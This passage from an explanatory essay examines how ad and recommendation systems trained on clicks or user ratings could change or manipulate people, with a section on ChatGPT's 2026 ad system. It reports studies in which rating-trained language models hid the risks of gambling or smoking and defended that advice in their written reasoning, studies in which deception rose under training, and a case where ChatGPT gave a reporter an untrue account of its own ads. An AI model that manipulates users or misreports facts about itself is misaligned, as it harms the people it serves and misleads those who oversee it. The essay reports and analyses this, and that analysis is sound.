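Something similar could happen when engineers at an ad platform compare two ranking models for a month and keep the one with the higher click rate, though this is an inference from the toy experiment. In an invented example, model A gets a click rate of 2.0% every week. Model B gets 1.9% in the first week, but its ads make people slightly more responsive, so its rate rises to 2.0%, 2.1% and then 2.2%. The engineers keep model B because its average is higher, at 2.05%, although no single auction rewarded it for changing anyone. They would see the same figures whether people had discovered a hobby or developed a gambling problem.

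The platform could find out whether the people had changed by showing both groups the same randomly chosen ads after the test. If model B's group still clicked more, B had changed the people, not just matched them with better ads. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each model between groups of users so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but failed in the toy news service.

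Some of the conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated come closer to changing people. In these, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. The trained model left out the dangers, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in what people want. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, which is too short to show a lasting change.

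### What a language model knows about why

A click model can find people who have just lost a job without any information about what job loss is. A language model has learned from text that people who lose a job often run short of money, and that a costly loan can make things worse. It also may not have to infer the job loss from habits, because people mention it in conversation.

This same general knowledge could reduce or increase the harm, depending on how the company uses it. In the job-loss example, 1,000 of the 100,000 users have recently lost their jobs. Suppose a language model correctly flags 950 of them and wrongly flags 50 other people. If the lender shows its loan ad only to the people flagged, 1,000 views cost users a net total of about $1,900. If it shows the ad only to everyone else, 1,000 views give users a net benefit of about $49.

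The company's training affects which of these happens. Before Williams and colleagues trained their model on ratings, it mostly gave sound advice about drinking and gambling, so it had the relevant knowledge. Training on the ratings could make the advice harmful without removing that knowledge. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the profile, and almost never reasoned its way back to sound advice. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these explanations are weak evidence about its causal understanding.

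El and Zou's second training method has models learn people's reasons as well as their choices. These models did slightly better in elections and on social media than models trained on choices alone, but about the same in sales, and deception rose under both methods. The reasons came from simulated buyers, and El and Zou note that a model may simply have learned to match the style those buyers favoured. Real customers' stated reasons could be unreliable too, since someone who bets to escape his debts may say he just enjoys football.

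A language model's general knowledge also isn't enough to determine what a product does to its buyers. The model can be used to identify that a loan might ruin some borrowers, but finding out whether a particular loan does so takes repayment records or an experiment. The practical advantage is that a company can describe a harm in words and use the model to look for it, without first collecting thousands of labelled cases.

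### Ads in chat assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. It chose which ads to show based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* reports that OpenAI first charged about $60 per thousand views. By November, advertisers could also run campaigns based on clicks or conversions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

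OpenAI's rules on using past chats to choose ads have varied. In February, users had to opt out to stop earlier conversations from influencing the ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), published in August, describes an opt-in. Unless users agree to personalised ads, the system relies on the current topic, their rough location and their device type. The policy may have changed, or the rules may vary by country.

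On 21 October, two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described how ChatGPT's ad system works. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and turns it into search queries. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a brand's new shoes, it may search for shoes suitable for hiking. The system retrieves ads that fit, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. It can also show no ad. The system also writes a short introduction that connects the ad to the conversation, separate from the advertiser's own text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

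In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads product, describes the goal as "generating user value" and says the company does not use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. The orchestrator assesses value to the user before value to the advertiser. But logs don't record user value directly, so the system needs a proxy for it. Help Net Security reports that views and taps are used to judge how well the advertising works. If clicks count heavily towards user value, or if OpenAI trains the introductions on them, the system could develop the same problems as one that openly maximises clicks.

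OpenAI also says it keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Datta told AdExchanger that its models distinguish people discussing their own mental health from people learning about the subject. This uses a language model's knowledge to protect people, and a click model has no comparable ability. It won't be perfect at this scale. If one conversation in a hundred were about the user's own mental health and the filter missed 1% of these, then at a million requests a minute about 100 of them would slip through every minute. (The request rate is a cautious reading of Datta's "millions of requests per minute", and the other figures are invented.)

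A rule about topics also misses people who reveal their situation only indirectly. In one AdExchanger example, a person asks for help formatting a résumé and gets an ad for a design tool, which is harmless and possibly useful. But a question about a résumé is also a sign that someone may have lost a job, and a system that learned from clicks on loan ads could respond to it by showing that person a loan ad.

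AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that a former OpenAI researcher who resigned over ChatGPT's ads warned that they could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She doesn't claim in the article that they already do. The same article shows that ChatGPT is a poor source on its own ads. ChatGPT told a reporter that she saw none because they appeared only on mobile phones, which OpenAI said was untrue.

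There is little independent evidence about how the system works. The blog post *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* describes ad traffic captured from the phones of consenting participants. One account got six ads in six conversations, each at least loosely related to the topic. For example, a question about a trip to Beijing brought an ad for Chinese food delivery. The post also reports that tracking continues after the click, through code on the shop's website that sends data on product views to OpenAI. It offers no evidence on whether past conversations affected the choice of ads.

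OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, because separate models choose the ads and write the answers. Search Engine Journal points out that this is the company's own description, not independent evidence. Advertisers can do little to verify it, since they see total views, clicks and conversions but not the conversations or the orchestrator's queries. Google tells advertisers slightly more about some of its AI searches by reporting a search term that approximates what the user wanted.

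Outside researchers could still run a test like the ones on Facebook's job ads. They could open many accounts and ask the same questions about household budgets from each, first mentioning a lost job in half of them. If those accounts got more ads for costly loans, the researchers would know that the system responds to job loss. They would need OpenAI's records to find out whether the system had learned this from clicks.
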